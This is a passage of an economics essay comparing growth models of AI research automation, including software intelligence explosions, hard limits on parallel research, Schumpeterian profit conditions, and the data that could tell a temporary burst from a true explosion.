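Most published forecasts use semi-endogenous growth models. Trammell criticises models of automated AI research for assuming that research can run in parallel without limit. He still thinks automation will probably produce an explosion, but he considers the usual argument for one incomplete, especially as a guide to timing.

Davidson and colleagues model a network of research sectors in which an advance in one sector makes research in others more productive, creating a technological feedback loop. In a second, economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to ideas.

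In a simplified case with two technologies, software and chips, the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip efficiency. If machines do all the research in both fields, growth explodes when the two values of λ/β add up to more than one. If machines do only part of the research in a field, its ratio is multiplied by that share. With ratios of 0.9 for software and 5 for chips, automating all software research alone is not quite enough, but automating 5 per cent of chip research as well brings the total to 0.9 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.15.

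This helps to explain why, in Davidson and colleagues' simulation, 5 per cent automation outside software is enough to produce the singularity within six years once software research is fully automated. A limit on parallel research could prevent that. In the simplified case, if coordination tools let only four fifths of the growth in research effort count, the total falls from 1.15 to 0.92 and there is no explosion. If technological growth is capped at 100 per cent a year, continuously compounded, technology could improve about 400-fold in six years, which is enormous but finite. A profit condition would weaken the economic loop, since a richer economy would pay for more research only as long as innovating remained profitable.

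In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether software could improve explosively on a fixed stock of chips. They define r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, which corresponds to λ/β. Their best guess for r is between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 after allowing for the shortage of chips for experiments.

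In one example, AI takes over the research and software first doubles in a month. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the one before, so the model reaches infinite progress in under three months. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. Growth eventually slows towards zero, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

Eth and Davidson expect long training runs, a possible bottleneck, to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because better algorithms can also shorten the runs. For example, a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could make runs a third as long and models ten times larger.

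Eth and Davidson's model sets no limit on how much parallel research can speed up software progress, and their projections leave out crowding. Suppose software could double at most once a month, however many AI researchers there were. With r at 3, it would then improve about 4,000-fold in a year. This limit rules out infinite improvement in a finite time, but most people would still call that year an explosion. If the limit were one doubling every six months, roughly the pace Eth and Davidson estimate for recent years, software would improve only fourfold in a year.

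A condition on profits matters less here than in a model of the whole economy, because one company could carry out the entire burst on its own chips without earning back the cost of each improvement before starting the next. But the company would have to keep using the chips for research even when customers would pay to use them.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) calculates what happens when a developer diverts AI researchers to other work, such as safety or beneficial applications. With λ/β at about 1.39, diverting a constant share only delays the explosion, but diverting a growing share can turn it into steady growth if the share reaches 47 per cent when AI is ten times as capable as today and 85 per cent when it is a thousand times as capable. The same arithmetic applies if the developer diverts them to paying customers. A profitable AI industry could therefore prevent an explosion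 by selling a growing share of its AI labour, although a company that expected an explosion would have a strong reason not to sell.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) covers the whole economy. In the model, investment in chips, hardware research and software research increases computing power, which lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Progress in hardware and software follows the standard research equation, with spending instead of the number of researchers as the input.

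*GATE* limits how efficient hardware and software can ever become, rather than how fast they improve. Hardware that is halfway to its physical limit on a logarithmic scale improves at half the rate it otherwise would. These limits have little effect in the first few years, when spending surges and a maximum on parallel research would matter most. Adding such a maximum would delay the date at which AI can do every task.

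It would not necessarily lower the forecast for the period after that date. *GATE* holds all technology outside AI constant, so once machines can do every task, output grows mainly because there are more machines, much as in the bottom row of the grid. Epoch AI notes that models of this kind often predict a plateau in growth. If *GATE* also included research on other technology, growth could keep rising even with a hard limit on that research. With a g_A of 1 per cent, the speed at which machines multiply would double every 69 years.

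*GATE* also has no competing firms. An imaginary social planner chooses all the investment to get the best outcome for everyone. Users can switch on an "R&D wedge" that makes the planner underestimate the benefits of research, as a private firm would if it captured only part of them. The wedge stays the same however fast technology moves. In a Schumpeterian economy it would grow, because faster innovation shortens the time an innovator stays ahead. Suppose an improvement benefits society by the same amount every year for ever, but the innovator earns that amount only until a better product arrives. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, society's benefit is 3 times the innovator's when a better product arrives every ten years and 11 times when one arrives every two. *GATE* with a fixed wedge would therefore predict too much research during an acceleration, unless the government made up the difference.

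In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the boldest forecast for technology in general. They estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour, and expect at least a century's worth of technological progress within a decade once AI can replace human researchers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation has no maximum either. The surge described earlier, with more than 300 years of progress in a decade, implies a usual pace of about 1.3 per cent a year. A century of progress in a decade would therefore need growth of about 13 per cent a year, and three centuries about 39 per cent. A maximum of 3 per cent would rule out both, while one of 20 per cent would allow only the first. MacAskill and Moorhouse do expect slower progress in fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as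 drug development, and faster progress in mathematics and computer science, so a single maximum for all technology looks too simple.

Models with hard limits on parallel research have no profit condition, but the Schumpeterian entry condition shows what firms would need to make the research worth funding. If each innovation is a 20 per cent improvement, growth of 39 per cent means that a better product arrives about every five and a half months. Firms would pay for research at that pace only if an innovation cost, relative to its annual profit, about a fifteenth of what it did in the earlier example. That could happen if AI makes research very cheap, but growth in the number of AI researchers does not by itself guarantee it.

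### A burst that looks like an explosion

A sudden rise in research effort can make growth accelerate for years even in an economy that is only approaching a hard limit. Suppose technology grows by 2 per cent a year today, the limit is 20 per cent a year, and research effort doubles every ten months. The next table compares this economy with one that has no limit but has the same initial crowding exponent (0.9). β is zero in both.

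| Year | Growth of technology with a 20% limit | Without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 11% | 19% |
| 4 | 15% | 40% |
| 5 | 18% | 84% |

After one year, no statistical office could tell the two economies apart. After two years, growth has nearly quadrupled in the economy with the limit, and many people would conclude that an explosion had begun. Each further doubling of research effort adds less, but this sign of the limit becomes clear only in the third year.

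The same problem affects forecasts for AI software. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the last, so the growth rate rises tenfold in about 17 months. If a limit capped progress at three times its initial pace, the path would be the same for the first year. After 17 months, software would have doubled about seven times instead of nine. Without the limit, all the remaining doublings would follow in the next two months.

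A semi-endogenous economy with λ below β can also have a burst of growth, as can software in Eth and Davidson's model when r is 0.7. Fast growth in the first year or two after automation is therefore weak evidence about the long run.

Trammell and Korinek argue that even a temporary burst of growth could also have permanent effects, because it could bring forward the technology needed for full automation. If full automation needs twice today's level of technology, reaching it takes 35 years at 2 per cent growth. Under the 3 per cent limit used earlier, a tenfold rise in research effort raises growth to 2.86 per cent and cuts the wait to 24 years. The economy then moves to the full-automation column of the grid.

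Full automation may come eventually even without such a burst. Trammell and Korinek point out that if technology makes workers more productive, wages keep rising. As long as people can build machines that do all human work at some price, those machines will eventually cost less than workers. AI may then affect when full automation happens more than whether it does.

### Data that would separate the cases early

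Output growth is a late and ambiguous signal, so forecasters need to look at the steps that lead to it.

| What to measure | What it would indicate |
|---|---|
| Time to reach a fixed research target as AI agents are added | If it stops falling, more agents no longer help and a hard limit is binding |
| Progress when a chip shortage stops research effort from growing | If progress hardly changes, the economy is near a hard limit or both exponents are low |
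| Length of training runs and experiments | If rounds get shorter, the limit itself is rising |
| Share of AI chips used for research | If it keeps falling as AI improves, an explosion is less likely |
| Profit a developer keeps after a rival matches its model | If little is left, Schumpeterian forces are strong |
| Time that automated factories need to build their own replacement value in new machines | If it is short, growth under full automation will start high |
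| Natural resources' share of income | If it rises well above 5 per cent, growth under full automation will be lower |

The first two rows require a good measure of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes averaging the growth rates of human labour, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI, weighted by spending on each. Suppose people account for 30 per cent of spending and their number grows by 40 per cent a year. Experiments account for 50 per cent and grow by 120 per cent, and running AI accounts for 20 per cent and grows by 300 per cent. Research effort then grows by 132 per cent a year. Someone who counted only the staff would put that growth at 40 per cent, and so overestimate the return to research more than threefold.

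AI companies hold most of these data. Eth and Davidson suggest that the companies should regularly measure software progress and disclose it to trusted outsiders. They also suggest that companies should commit to extra precautions before developing systems that would push progress across the field past some threshold, such as five times the recent pace. Outsiders would need figures for both research effort and progress to tell a burst from an explosion.

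The signs of full automation to look for are in factories and national accounts. In their 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek found no sign that growth was rising or that information technology was coming to dominate the capital stock. Any increase in capital's share of income was modest, and there was little evidence of a boom in machines that build machines. But they warn that these findings cannot rule out a sudden change, because economic statistics would give little advance warning of a burst of growth that starts in AI research.

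Official statistics may also miss part of the change once it begins. Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that official figures understate growth in US output by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. It also estimated that the gap could widen to 2 points by 2028. Under the 3 per cent limit, automating research adds less than 0.4 percentage points to growth after 30 years if research effort does not jump at the start, so an error of 0.3 points could hide almost all of the increase.
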